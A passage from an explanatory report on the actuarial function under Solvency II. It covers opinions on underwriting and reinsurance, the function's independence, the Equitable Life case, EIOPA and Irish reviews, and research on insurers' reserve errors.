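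How the function reviews underwriting depends on the type of insurance. For household or car insurance, where a pricing model sets most premiums with little discretion, Williams and colleagues suggest reviewing the model and its inputs regularly. For commercial insurance, they consider it important to analyse how far actual premiums differ from modelled ones. If no model exists, the function might examine a sample of individual risks.

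### Will the reinsurance pay when the insurer needs it?

Article 272(7) requires the opinion on reinsurance to include an analysis of the adequacy of the insurer's risk profile and underwriting policy, its reinsurers (taking into account their credit standing), the cover it can expect under stress, and the calculation of the amounts recoverable from reinsurers and similar vehicles.

A common reinsurance contract pays the part of a loss above a threshold, up to a limit. With "40 in excess of 10", the insurer bears the first 10 of a storm loss, the reinsurer pays the next 40, and the insurer bears anything above 50. If the storm costs 60, the insurer loses 20, but a director who knows only that the company "has cover above 10" may expect it to lose 10.

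The next table applies this contract to the insurer from the first balance-sheet example, which had own funds of 100 and a Solvency Capital Requirement of 60. It excludes tax and the price of the reinsurance.

| What happens | Loss the insurer bears | Own funds left |
|---|---|---|
| Storm of 60, no reinsurance | 60 | 40 |
| Storm of 60, reinsurer pays in full | 20 | 80 |
| Storm of 60, reinsurer can pay only half | 40 | 60 |
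| Storm of 60, but the contract counts it as three events of 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Storm of 60, then one of 30 after the cover has run out | 50 | 50 |

The reinsurance keeps the insurer above its requirement after one storm, but two moderately bad storms take it below. The case in the fourth row also affects the balance sheet after the storm. If the insurer has recorded 40 as recoverable and the reinsurer owes only 30, its own funds are 10 lower than it reports. On this point, the opinion on reinsurance overlaps with the review of the provisions.

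The Irish guidance includes stress tests for most of these cases. The holder should consider disputes over contract wording, a large reinsurer's ability to pay during a crisis, and losses that fall outside the cover, such as a run of smaller catastrophes. The guidance also suggests reverse stress testing, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to the cause, for example by finding how large a shock would use up all the reinstatements (the insurer's rights to restore its cover after a loss). In the example, one reinstatement would cut the cost of the second storm from 30 to 10. The tests should include significant events that the insurer has experienced. LCP recommends something similar because directors tend to remember the worst recent year and want to know how the current contracts would have performed in it.

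The Central Bank expects the holder to take account of every material agreement, letter and understanding that affects the reinsurance, not just the original contracts. A side letter in which the insurer promised to repay the reinsurer could undo the protection. The holder should also check that the reinsurance matches the policies it covers. The two don't match if, for example, the reinsurer can cancel next year but the insurer has promised customers ten years of cover.

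LCP gives an example of a risk that contract-by-contract checks can miss. An insurer may have a rule that no reinsurer should carry more than 20% of any layer of cover, and every layer can comply while the whole programme depends heavily on one company. LCP also warns that capital models, which are calibrated to a one-in-200 loss, may be less reliable for the one-in-10 or one-in-20 losses on which insurers usually base reinsurance decisions.

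Under the 2016 guidance, if the reinsurance is unusual for the insurer's risks, the holder should recommend alternatives where appropriate and compare how they would perform in the stress tests. In the example, cover of 50 in excess of 10 would reduce the insurer's share of the storm of 60 from 20 to 10. Cover of 40 in excess of 20 should cost less than the current cover and would still leave the insurer with 20 of that storm, but its share of a storm of 30 would rise from 10 to 20. The best choice depends on the prices and on how much loss the board will accept.

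The Central Bank of Ireland currently expects the holder of the actuarial function to consider whether a reinsurance contract serves mainly to reduce the capital requirement while ignoring similar risks, or the same risks at other levels of loss, and to comment on whether that is appropriate. It now proposes to drop this expectation. William Fry's *Central Bank Consults on Revised Domestic Actuarial Regime for Irish (Re)Insurers* reported that holders would no longer have to recommend alternative structures or comment on the motivation for the reinsurance. Holders could still raise the issue, but one who suspected that a contract mainly improved the solvency ratio could no longer cite an instruction to comment on it. The Central Bank would also add two items: the effect of reinsurance on the risk margin, and the danger that the collateral behind a reinsurer's promise loses value just as the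 reinsurer fails. The expectations on underwriting would stay largely the same, according to KPMG's *Summary of Consultation Paper 171 on the Domestic Actuarial Regime* (2026). The consultation closes on 20 October 2026, so the proposals are not final.

### An opinion is not a veto

The law does not define "opinion", and practitioners were initially unsure what it meant. In February and March 2014, Williams and colleagues surveyed members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries online about the actuarial function. Of the 43 respondents, about 80% described their role as equivalent to a senior or chief actuary. Of the 41 who answered on reinsurance, 25 (61%) knew the rules but were unsure how to meet them, and nine were clear. On underwriting, 25 of 40 were unsure and seven were clear.

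The survey is weak evidence about practice today. The respondents chose to take part, nobody checked who they were or whether they answered twice, and Solvency II did not apply until almost two years later. It does show that experienced actuaries did not find these duties self-explanatory. Their views on delegation may matter more for the quality of the opinions. Of 42 respondents, 20 said they would be comfortable delegating the function's work to suitably qualified underwriters, and 21 to suitably qualified reinsurance teams. The question covered all the function's work, so the answers don't show that they would let underwriters write the opinion on underwriting. But the board is unlikely to learn much new from an opinion that relies heavily on the teams that made the decisions.

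Williams and colleagues concluded that an opinion is a view on practices and outcomes from people with actuarial skills, not a formal sign-off. They did not want the function to police the underwriters or rubber-stamp their work. They described two ways of forming the view. The function can work only from the data and its knowledge of the market, in which case the board may receive two conflicting recommendations and have to choose between them. Or it can work closely with the underwriters and give one judgement on the whole operation. The second is easier for a board to use, but the directors may not see a disagreement that they should have seen.

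Suppose the function concludes that the price of 100 is too low and the underwriters want to keep it. The function must state its conclusion, give reasons and recommend a remedy, and the Central Bank of Ireland expects holders of the function to draw the board's attention to any material concern. The board then decides. Under Article 40 of the Directive, it is ultimately responsible for the insurer's compliance with the law. Under EIOPA's governance guidelines, the insurer should document the board's decisions and how it took account of information from the risk-management system. The directors may keep the price, and they might have a good reason, such as customers who also buy profitable home insurance or a competitor that is about to leave the market.

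A veto would prevent some bad decisions, but it would also make the function jointly responsible for the business plan. A year later, it would have to judge provisions for policies whose price it had approved, and might be slow to admit that the price was wrong. The function has some leverage without a veto, because its duties on the provisions are stronger than its duty to give an opinion. Once the insurer has sold the policies, the best estimate has to reflect expected claims of 75.6, even if the board preferred 72. The directors can reject the advice on price, but should not be able to keep the resulting loss out of the accounts. This works only if the function sticks to its estimate when managers dispute the inflation assumption again.

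### What if the opinion arrives after the plan?

The yearly report can come in parts and the law sets no date for it, so Williams and colleagues suggested that firms could report on each task when the work is done. That would mean reporting on reinsurance at the annual renewal, on underwriting during business planning, and on the provisions after the year-end valuation. A single report is simpler to produce but can reach the board months after the decisions it discusses.

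Suppose the board approves the 2027 plan in November 2026, with premiums of 100 and expected claims of 72. The insurer renews its reinsurance on 1 January and sells policies at an even rate through the year. In late April, the board receives an opinion that claims inflation will turn the planned profit into a loss of 4.4. If new prices take two months to introduce, the insurer will have sold half of the year's policies by then, at a loss of 2.2. It could buy more reinsurance mid-year, but perhaps on worse terms. If the board had received the same opinion in October, the insurer could have changed the price of every policy.

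Delay can also affect what the actuaries write. LCP reports that tight planning timetables often make it hard for the function to contribute to the plan as it develops, and that actuaries who come in late may end up justifying parts of it after the fact. This is plausible, since an actuary who criticises the plan in April is telling the directors that they approved a bad one, while in October the actuary would only be telling them that a draft needs work. LCP sells advice on these reports and gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happens. LCP recommends that the board receive the actuary's first observations and challenges before approving the plan, even if the formal opinion follows later.

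Early challenges can be simple. LCP's examples include asking why the insurer expects to sell more policies while raising prices, and comparing the claims in the plan with those of past years. If claims have taken a growing share of premiums for three years and the plan assumes that stricter selection of customers will reverse this, the board should know how much of the planned profit depends on that assumption.

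For reinsurance, LCP says that the opinion usually comes after the main purchases. It sees some benefit in this, because the function can look at the decision from a different angle and identify information the board lacked, in time for the next renewal. But the opinion then comes too late to fix a gap in the current contract. If the storm of 60 arrives in March, an opinion in June can't reduce the 20 that the insurer has to bear.

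## How independent is the function in practice?

The actuarial function coordinates the calculation of the technical provisions and then tells the board whether the calculation is reliable. At the motor insurer in the earlier examples, the actuary whose team chose a development factor of 1.524 at the end of 2025 may also have to report a year later that it was too low. People are slow to notice their own mistakes and reluctant to announce them. The actuary could also hesitate because recommending the higher factor would reduce this year's profit by 20, and the managers who see that fall influence the actuary's pay and career.

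Self-review and pressure need different remedies. A second actuary who repeats the work can catch an error that the first one overlooked. Protection against pressure depends on whom the actuary reports to, who sets their pay and who can end their contract. An insurer can solve one problem without solving the other. For example, a consultant who took no part in the calculation isn't reviewing their own work, but still wants the contract renewed.

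### What the law protects and what it leaves open

Article 268 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* requires insurers to organise themselves so that each of the four key functions is free from influences that could compromise its ability to work objectively, fairly and independently. Each function reports to the board and must promptly tell it about any major problem in its area. The people in each function must have enough authority, resources and expertise, and unrestricted access to all the information they need. They may approach any member of staff on their own initiative.

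The right of access would help in the motor insurer's case, where unpaid invoices made claims look too low. An actuary who could get information only through the head of claims would depend on the person whose department had fallen behind. Under Article 268, the actuary can ask the clerks who enter the invoices. An actuary who discovers a large shortfall in September must also tell the board without waiting for the yearly report.

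Under Article 275 of the same Regulation, the variable pay of people in the key functions must not depend on the performance of the units and areas they control. This rules out paying the actuary a share of the motor department's profit. It is less clear whether it rules out a bonus based on the whole company's profit, which the provisions affect just as much. If the company put 5% of its profit into a bonus pool, the higher development factor would reduce the pool by 1, and the actuary would share in that loss.

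Article 42 of the Directive requires holders of the function to be "fit", meaning suitably qualified, knowledgeable and experienced, and "proper", meaning honest and of good repute. The insurer must notify the supervisor of each appointment. This check can keep out someone who is incompetent or has a record of dishonesty, but it reveals little about whether a competent and honest person will stand up to a chief executive.

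Under Guideline 46 of EIOPA's guidelines on governance, an insurer that gives the function additional tasks should take appropriate measures against potential conflicts of interest. But Article 48 already assigns the function both coordinating the calculation and judging it, so the guideline doesn't clearly cover the conflict between those two tasks. The law is much stricter about internal audit. Under Article 271 of the Regulation, internal auditors may not take responsibility for any other function, except under narrow conditions that mostly help small insurers.

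The insurer still chooses the holder of the actuarial function, and the Directive doesn't require the supervisor's agreement to dismiss that person. The coming duty to explain a replacement to the supervisor should make it riskier to remove an actuary for an unwelcome estimate, but an insurer could describe such a dismissal as a reorganisation.

Reporting to the board is the function's main protection against managers, but it works only if the directors are willing and able to disagree with those managers. Many boards include the chief executive and the finance director. The other directors may have no actuarial training and may rely on these executives to explain the actuary's figures.

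### Equitable Life, where the actuary was also the chief executive

At Equitable Life, a British insurer owned by its policyholders, one person served as both appointed actuary and chief executive. UK law at the time required every life insurer to have an appointed actuary, who valued what the company owed and advised the board. Roy Ranson took that post in 1982, became chief executive as well in 1991, and held both posts until 1997.

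Because Ranson held both posts, the board missed a disagreement it would otherwise have heard. As appointed actuary, he advised the directors on how large a bonus the company could afford to add to its customers' policies, but as chief executive he was also responsible for attracting customers, which generous bonuses made easier. A separate actuary could have argued for a lower bonus, and the chief executive would have had to answer.

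Equitable had also sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, a fixed rate for turning savings into a lifelong income. When market rates fell below the guaranteed rate in the 1990s, the company cut the final bonuses of customers who used the guarantee, which cancelled most of the guarantee's value. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against this practice. The ruling cost Equitable about £1.5 billion. The company failed to find a buyer, stopped selling policies in December 2000 and cut the value of many pension policies by 16% the following year.

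The Treasury asked Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, to investigate the case, and he reported in March 2004. He found that Equitable had for years promised its policyholders more than its assets could support. The non-executive directors were poorly equipped to challenge the actuarial advice and relied on the executives who gave it. Penrose placed most of the blame on the company and treated the regulators' failures as secondary. But the regulators had known that one man held both posts, and in 2008 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies, criticised the Department of Trade and Industry for allowing it.

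Combining the posts of chief executive and actuary cannot explain the whole collapse. Equitable had sold the guarantees for decades before 1991, and it failed three years after separating the roles. A separate actuary might have given the same advice. But from 1991 to 1997, Equitable had no second person with actuarial knowledge and a duty to tell the board when the chief executive was wrong.

The UK regulator abolished the post of appointed actuary at the end of 2004 and made the directors responsible for the valuation, with advice from an actuarial function holder who could not also be chair or chief executive. The Treasury also asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the actuarial profession, which until then had set its own standards. He recommended independent oversight, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which also oversees accountants, took this on in 2006.

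### What EIOPA found when Solvency II began

The most detailed evidence on the function's independence across Europe is EIOPA's *Peer Review of Key Functions* (2018), in which staff from EIOPA and some national supervisors examined how all the supervisors do their work. The review covered the 28 countries then in the EU, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, with 2016 as its reference year. All 31 supervisors completed a questionnaire, and in April and May 2017 the reviewers made 8 visits and held 30 conference calls.

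The table shows how many supervisors had seen arrangements that could weaken a function's independence. Some rows cover several key functions because EIOPA did not count actuaries separately.

| Arrangement | Supervisors that reported it, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| One person holds the actuarial and risk management functions | 28 |
| A key function holder also has operational tasks | 28 |
| The holder of the actuarial, risk management or compliance function sits on the board | 26 |
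| A board member oversees a key function that an outside provider performs | 21 |
| A key function holder is subordinate to another holder or to the head of an operational department | 15 |
| The actuarial function holder also calculates technical provisions | 10 |

The last row is the clearest case of self-review, and its ten countries were Croatia, the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. EIOPA saw a high probability of conflicts of interest, because the holder should give an independent view of the methods and results. It attributed the overlap partly to history, since the holder often came from the department that calculated provisions or set prices. Some holders in the Czech Republic also set prices, and some in Bulgaria and Ireland ran the underwriting department, even though the function has to give an opinion on that department's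 policy.

EIOPA distinguishes coordinating a calculation from carrying it out, but the line is hard to draw in a small department. For example, a function holder who approves the development factors and has a junior colleague enter them in a spreadsheet has made all the important decisions without carrying out the calculation.

Supervisors dealt with the overlap in different ways. In Lithuania, an outside company checked the results when the function holder was also responsible for the calculation. In Malta, the supervisor wanted a committee or the board to be able to challenge the work. The Czech supervisor accepted the combination only for a limited time and required its most complex insurers to remove all potential conflicts. Where a conflict remained, the supervisor wanted the insurer to move it to the highest possible level, preferably the board. Of these approaches, only the Lithuanian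 one guarantees that another expert will look at the figures, though a Maltese committee could also provide this check if it included an actuary.

Subordination exposes the function to pressure. Subordinate actuarial function holders most often worked under the head of risk management, but some worked under the finance director, who answers for the profit that higher provisions would reduce. EIOPA worried less about subordination in the organisation chart than about holders who had to follow a superior's instructions or could reach the board only through that superior. It advised supervisors not to accept either arrangement and said that the board should be responsible for a subordinate holder's pay.

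Outsourcing gives insurers access to specialists they could not hire. The insurer should still appoint someone on its staff who knows enough to challenge the provider, and 26 of the 31 supervisors required this. But 16 supervisors did not supervise the providers at all, and only ten considered the workload of a provider that served several unconnected insurers. An actuary with fifteen clients may be independent of each but have little time to examine any one company's claims.

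Supervisors rarely used formal powers. Most discussed their concerns with the insurer and let it choose a remedy, although some refused appointments. Several supervisors didn't know how often function holders in their market combined roles, and some had not assessed holders appointed before 2016. EIOPA sent recommendations to 18 supervisors, telling five of them to do more to ensure that holders were independent and had a direct line to the board.

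These findings describe the first year of Solvency II, when many insurers were still adapting. EIOPA reported the frequency of most arrangements only in broad bands, such as "rarely" for less than 5% of a country's insurers, and warned that the data on combined functions were incomplete. The review shows that arrangements with an obvious conflict were widespread, but it does not compare the estimates of insurers with and without such arrangements, so it cannot show whether independence made the provisions more accurate.

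Two years later, EIOPA checked what the 18 supervisors had done. According to its *Follow-up Report on Peer Review of Key Functions* (2021), 12 had fully implemented the recommendations by January 2021 and six had done so partly. Together they had fulfilled 24 of the 38 recommended actions (63%). They did worse on the actions that bear most directly on independence, fulfilling two of four on operational tasks and only one of five on subordination, in Greece.

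The result for subordination looks worse than it was because EIOPA used "partially fulfilled" for actions that were well advanced but incomplete. In Belgium, the delay was due to a law that required the holder of the risk management function to sit on the management committee. Parliament approved a change to the law in May 2021, four months after the cut-off.

But the successes are also less informative than they look, because the follow-up relied on supervisors' assessments of their own progress, although EIOPA asked 14 of them for more information and held calls with six. The follow-up also measured changes in supervision, such as a new handbook or notification form, so a supervisor could fulfil a recommendation while the same actuaries at an insurer continued to both calculate and review its provisions.

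The Reserve Bank of New Zealand found a similar risk. Insurers there have appointed actuaries, whose legal duties include giving impartial advice to the board and senior management. The bank's *Thematic review of the appointed actuary role*, published in June 2020, covered 15 of the country's 87 licensed insurers. It found that insurers valued the actuaries' reports highly and that many of the actuaries regularly had their most important work peer reviewed. It also warned that senior management's influence and who the actuaries report to could make them less impartial. A sample of 15 can't show how common the problem is, and the review warned of a risk but did not count biased reports. The concern is still notable because it arose under a different law and involved actuaries whose work insurers valued.

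### What small insurers may combine

The most common combination in EIOPA's review was the actuarial function with risk management. Until now, an insurer could combine the two if it could justify this by its size and the simplicity of its business. From 30 January 2027, the amended Directive will generally require separate holders. The main exception is for small and non-complex insurers, which may still combine the actuarial function with risk management, compliance or a seat on the board.

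Cost is the main argument for the exception. An insurer with twelve employees can't keep four specialists busy. Qualified people may also be scarce, and Slovakia's supervisor told EIOPA that insurers had difficulty finding suitable actuaries. Outsourcing the function instead would give the company an actuary who knows less about the business.

The permitted combinations carry different risks. The actuarial and risk management functions both exist to find problems, so a person who holds both has no obvious reason to hide one, but the company loses a second opinion, for example on a risk model that the actuarial function helped to build. An actuarial function holder who sits on the board has a stronger conflict, because they help to approve the business plan and must then give an opinion on its prices. EIOPA recommended that supervisors check whether the other directors challenge such a colleague.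 It cited Lithuania, where an outside auditor periodically assesses the holder's work.

The exception applies to the companies that most need strong checks on their estimates. A small insurer learns slowly from comparing its estimates with experience, so its actuary's judgement has a larger influence on the result. An independent review every few years might cost less than a separate holder for each of the four key functions, and would address the self-review problem more directly.

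### Ireland's second actuary

Ireland goes further than EU law by giving the actuary a direct line to the supervisor, to protect against pressure, and by using an outside actuary, to protect against self-review. The current rules are in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Domestic Actuarial Regime and Related Governance Requirements under Solvency II* (2018). The holder of the actuarial function needs the Central Bank's approval before taking up the post and must belong to a recognised actuarial association. At the largest insurers, which the Central Bank classes as "high impact", the holder must be an employee. This gives the holder better access to the company but makes them more dependent on it.

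Each year the holder must send the Central Bank a signed opinion on the technical provisions, on the same date as the insurer sends its annual figures. The prescribed form includes a statement that the calculation is reliable and adequate, with space for limitations and recommended improvements. Managers can argue with the holder before the opinion is signed, but they can't keep it from the supervisor. The holder also has a personal reason to resist an estimate that will look indefensible later, because their name is on the opinion.

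Insurers in all but the lowest category must also hire a reviewing actuary to examine the provisions and the holder's opinion. The table shows the minimum frequency of these reviews and the effect of a rule that no firm may carry out more than three in a row.

| Insurer's category | Review at least every | Time before a new firm must take over |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | 2 years | 6 years |
| Medium high impact | 3 years | 9 years |
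| Medium low impact | 5 years | 15 years |
| Low impact | no review required | |

The reviewing actuary can't be an employee of the insurer and should not have helped to prepare the provisions. If the insurer outsources the actuarial function or the calculation, the reviewer must come from another firm. For important lines of non-life business, the Central Bank of Ireland expects the reviewer to recalculate the provisions. At the motor insurer, a reviewer who recalculated them from separate triangles for damage and injuries would have found the problem with the single factor of 1.524, but one who read only the holder's explanation might have found it reasonable.

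The board then has to consider the review. It should tell the Central Bank when it has done so, report any material issues, and either present a plan or justify doing nothing. Large non-life insurers also need a reserving committee, which meets at least quarterly and includes an independent director alongside the actuary and the heads of claims, underwriting and finance. When a change in claims handling might affect the provisions, the committee records whether the change will save money or only alter the date of payment. The motor insurer's managers had a reason to prefer the convenient answer to that question.

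The reviewing actuary is still not fully independent. The insurer chooses and pays the reviewer, as an AI developer would if it hired its own outside evaluators. The reviewer may work for the firm that audits the insurer's accounts if the two teams are separate. At medium-sized insurers, the reviewer may come from the insurer's own corporate group. However, the Central Bank can demand a different reviewer if the board hasn't shown that the first one is independent.

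The Central Bank of Ireland's consultation *CP171* (2026) proposes changing these rules. According to William Fry, it would require the function holder to report directly to the board or a board committee on actuarial matters, and insurers to send every peer review report to the Central Bank. Insurers now have to send one only when the Central Bank asks. These changes would make it harder for managers to keep bad news from the board or the regulator.

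Other proposals would relax the regime. A repeat review by the same actuary could be narrower if the board approved, which would give the directors some control over what the reviewer examines. The holder would no longer have to give an opinion on the insurer's own risk and solvency assessment. These rules would no longer require large insurers to employ the holder, although the Central Bank would still expect it. The Central Bank will publish a feedback statement after reviewing the responses.

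Ireland's pre-approval requirement is also under review. An external review found that Ireland's list of roles requiring approval was much longer than other countries' lists, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026). In November 2026 the Central Bank proposed cutting the list from 57 roles to 23, according to The Legal 500's *CP175 Reforms* (2026). Boards and key control functions would stay on it, so the holder of the actuarial function will probably still need approval. Firms would still have to do their own fitness checks for roles that leave the list, according to Dillon Eustace's *Central Bank Of Ireland Publishes Consultation Paper 175* (2026). The consultation runs until 17 February 2027.

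### The UK's Chief Actuary and professional discipline

In the UK, the Chief Actuary holds the function, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers, must approve the person in advance. EIOPA praised the British and Irish supervisors for examining candidates more closely at high-risk insurers, sometimes with interviews, and for meeting holders regularly after their appointment. These meetings let the actuary raise a concern without making a formal complaint against the employer.

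The UK also relies on personal accountability. The Chief Actuary is subject to conduct rules for senior managers, which include a duty to disclose information that the regulators would reasonably expect to receive. The PRA can fine people who break the rules or ban them from such posts. An actuary under pressure can tell the chief executive that staying silent would put the actuary's own career at risk. But the duty depends on the actuary judging a problem serious enough to disclose, whereas the holder of the Irish post has to send an opinion every year, even when nothing seems wrong.

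Professional bodies also help protect the function's independence. An actuary who signs a misleading report can face a disciplinary case and lose the qualification, which no employer can restore. The threat is weaker in practice because someone outside the company usually has to learn what happened, and the evidence may emerge only years later, when claims exceed the estimate. Misconduct may also be hard to prove if the estimate was low but defensible at the time.

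The UK government has decided not to regulate actuaries by statute. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge*, reported that the Treasury wants the FRC to keep overseeing actuaries on a voluntary, contractual basis. Under such an arrangement, the FRC's authority comes from agreement with the profession and does not extend to people outside the profession who calculate provisions.

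Ireland may soon have the same gap. When the Central Bank drafted its regime, the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2015) objected that the draft did not explicitly require an actuary to provide the opinions. The final rules required the function holder to belong to an actuarial association, but the Central Bank now proposes to remove that requirement. It could still insist on an actuary when it approves candidates. If it approved someone who did not belong to an association, that person would answer to the insurer and the Central Bank, but no professional body could discipline them.

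## Does the function catch errors?

Protecting an actuary from pressure is only useful if the actuary's report shows the board what is wrong, the board acts on it, and the provisions end up closer to what the insurer later pays. Supervisors in Ireland and Finland have checked the reports. There is much less evidence on what boards do with them, and most research on the accuracy of insurers' estimates uses data from the United States, where the rules are different. Anyone who wants to copy the function, for AI developers or anyone else, needs to assess the reports, the board's response and the accuracy of the estimates separately, because an insurer can produce a good report every year without correcting any of its estimates.

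### Are the reports good?

The Central Bank of Ireland reviewed 26 insurers' signed opinions on their technical provisions, and the longer reports supporting them, for the end of 2016, the first year of Solvency II. It checked whether the actuarial function holders had followed the rules and looked at how they could make the documents more useful. It sent the holders its findings in a letter, *Feedback on Actuarial Opinions on Technical Provisions and Actuarial Reports* (2017).

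The Central Bank judged the reports to be generally of a high standard, but the opinions were less informative. Most reports had a section on recommended improvements, and only three holders included one in their opinion. Some holders described numerous examples of relying on other people's work in the report, then declared in the opinion that they had not materially done so. Some described numerous limitations in the report and mentioned none in the opinion. Anyone who read only the opinion would have thought the estimate more certain than the holder did.

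The form may be partly to blame. *Feedback from the first full year of ARTP and AOTP* (2017) (the actuarial report and opinion), the slides from a professional meeting held a week after the letter, gives the standard wording. It includes ready-made statements that the holder has not relied materially on others and that there are no material limitations. At the same meeting, a working party of actuaries said the holder could sign, sign with a qualification, or refuse to sign. The members were unsure how serious a problem had to be before they should qualify an opinion. An actuary who wanted better injury data but believed the total was sound might well have left the comment out to avoid casting doubt on the figure. The Central Bank answered that holders could add comments to the form without qualifying the opinion.

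The other weaknesses concerned the content that a board would need in order to question an estimate:

- Holders generally reported uncertainty poorly and did not communicate it properly to boards.
- Few of the insurers that used simplified models estimated how much the simplification changed the result.
- Holders often called an effect immaterial but rarely defined the threshold.
- The analysis of past experience varied widely in quality. In the weaker reports, the holder examined only a few assumptions and often did not explain how the results affected the new ones.
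- Some holders gave too little detail on a material worsening in their own company's claims, and some filled pages with company history.

The invented motor insurer shows the effect of the first two gaps. A holder could truthfully write that the insurer's last development factor "is based on limited data", and few directors would react. They would probably react if the holder added that a factor of 1.15 instead of 1.10 would raise the reserve by 18.

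The Central Bank also expected holders to distinguish random variation from changes that cast doubt on the assumptions, but few did. Its sample of 26 insurers was small, the letter does not explain how the bank chose them, and some of the faults may have disappeared as holders gained practice.

Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta (FIN-FSA), found similar faults in life insurers' reports for 2021. It published its review in August 2023, in Finnish as *Teema-arvio henkivakuutusyhtiöiden aktuaaritoimintojen raporteista 2021* and in an English summary, *Thematic review of reports by life insurance undertakings' actuarial functions in 2021*. The reviewers checked whether the reports met the legal requirements and served their purpose. They used the Finnish actuarial standard as their benchmark and graded each insurer's report on a four-step scale, from no notable shortcomings to major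 ones.

The quality of the reports varied greatly. Some were plainly the previous year's text with new numbers, and some gave opinions with very general reasons or none. The main message was sometimes hard or impossible to find, because the important points were in the middle of descriptions of processes or missing. Reports split into several documents were less useful than single ones, and it was not always clear which documents belonged to the report. In its English summary, FIN-FSA called the reports' low usability for management the main shortcoming.

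Finanssivalvonta suggested that actuaries imagine themselves on the board and ask what they would learn from the report if they had read the previous one. It also recommended a short slide presentation alongside the full text.

The reviewers generally did not check whether the information in the reports was correct or the processes were appropriate, though they could point out contradictions. An insurer could therefore have earned a good grade with a clear, well-argued report on provisions that were 10% too low. The Irish review has the same limit, because the Central Bank assessed documents and published no comparison of the estimates with later claims.

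### Do boards act on them?

Neither supervisor reported which recommendations the boards accepted or what the insurers then changed, but the Finnish review gives some indirect evidence. It found that many reports contained no clear recommendations, so the directors had nothing specific to accept or refuse. The best reports also recorded what had happened to the previous year's recommendations.

The wording of the actuary's recommendations matters. Suppose the actuary at the motor insurer writes that the growing share of injury claims "should be monitored". The board can simply note this, and a year later nobody can tell whether it took the advice. If the actuary instead recommends using a factor of 1.654 for 2026 accidents, which raises the reserve by 20, the directors have to agree or give a reason for refusing.

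Finanssivalvonta had the impression that several functions were trying to convince managers that they had complied with the law, and it thought this approach rarely leads to open discussion. It recommended that the holder present the report to the board in person, even if a board committee has already discussed it. Finnish law also requires a separate "responsible actuary", who has a right to hear from the board what it has done about the actuary's proposals. Finanssivalvonta argued that this right means little if somebody else presents the report, and that the same applies to the actuarial function.

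The Reserve Bank of New Zealand found that insurers there valued their actuaries' reports highly. That is encouraging, but directors can value a report because it confirms their own view. A supervisor could learn more by taking a hundred recommendations from one year's reports and checking two years later which ones insurers had carried out, which ones boards had refused, and why.

### Measuring a wrong estimate

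Researchers usually judge an insurer's estimate with hindsight, much as the function does when it compares estimates with experience. Weiss, Cheng and Lin (2024), in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*, did this for US property-casualty insurers, which sell cover such as motor, home and liability insurance. For each insurer and year from 1999 to 2010, they calculated a reserve error:

$E_t = \dfrac{L_t - L_{t+5}}{A_t}$

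Here $L_t$ is the insurer's estimate, at the end of year $t$, of the total cost of all claims that had occurred by then. $L_{t+5}$ is its estimate for the same claims five years later, and $A_t$ is its assets. A positive error means the insurer set aside too much, and a negative one too little. For example, the insurer Nationwide estimated the cost at $35,864 million at the end of 2006 and $35,694 million at the end of 2011, so its first estimate was $170 million too high.

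The motor insurer in the earlier examples estimated that its accidents up to 2025 would cost 570 in total, and a year later raised that estimate to 588.5. If it had assets of 1,000 and nothing else changed in the following four years, its error would be about −1.9%.

Weiss and colleagues classed insurers as "weak" if they had unusual results on at least four of the financial ratios that US regulators monitor, and as "healthy" otherwise. The average error was −7.3% of assets at weak insurers and +3.7% at healthy ones. Some of those ratios measure how much an insurer has had to raise its earlier reserves, so part of this gap follows from the definition of "weak". But weak insurers also have a motive to underestimate, since a low estimate makes a company in trouble look solvent.

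### Employees and outside actuaries

US property-casualty insurers must have an "appointed actuary" certify their reserves, and this person may be an employee or an outside consultant. In the sample of 7,455 yearly observations, 28% were of insurers with an in-house actuary. These insurers tend to be larger, and together they hold about 60% of the industry's reserves.

Weiss and colleagues tested whether an in-house actuary's closer knowledge of the company outweighs their dependence on its managers. They compared companies that had in-house actuaries with those that had outside ones, controlling for taxes, size, type of business, growth, reinsurance and other factors. They then repeated the comparison on 1,411 observations with an in-house actuary and 1,411 similar ones with an outside actuary. The table shows how much lower or higher the estimates were with an in-house actuary, as a percentage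 of assets. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, made managers of listed companies more accountable for their accounts.

| Insurers | Matched sample | Full sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, not listed on a stock exchange | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| Weak, listed, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Weak, listed, after the Act | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Healthy, not listed | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The rows for listed insurers add up several of the paper's coefficients. The +0.5 is not statistically significant, and the paper gives no test for the differences after the Act. The clearest result is in the first row, where the difference is 3% of assets. For an insurer with assets of 1,000 and own funds of 100, that is 30, or nearly a third of its own funds. For a healthy insurer of the same size, the difference is only 3. Independence therefore seems to matter most when a company is in trouble.

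A second result in the paper is less secure. In the matched sample, weak listed insurers with outside actuaries became more cautious after the Act, but those with in-house actuaries did not. That sample had only 455 observations of weak insurers. The full sample had 1,399, and in it both groups became more cautious, by about 3% of assets.

The study has limits that affect even the first row. Insurers choose their actuaries, and managers who want a low estimate may prefer an employee they can influence. Matching can correct for size or type of business but not for managers' intentions. The study also has no unchecked group, because US accounting guidance requires an additional outside review when an employee certifies the reserves. Weiss and colleagues think this makes the measured difference smaller than it would otherwise be.

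The sample also leaves out some of the worst cases. The researchers dropped 177 observations in which the original estimate differed from the later one by more than 50%. They also needed figures from five years later, so the sample may omit a bad estimate if the insurer collapsed soon afterwards.

Reducing under-reserving also does not always make estimates more accurate. Healthy insurers set aside too much on average, so the slightly lower estimates that came with in-house actuaries were closer on average to the eventual cost. After the Act, the errors of healthy listed insurers grew in absolute size because they over-reserved more. A US supervisor might accept that as caution, but under Solvency II it would be an error.

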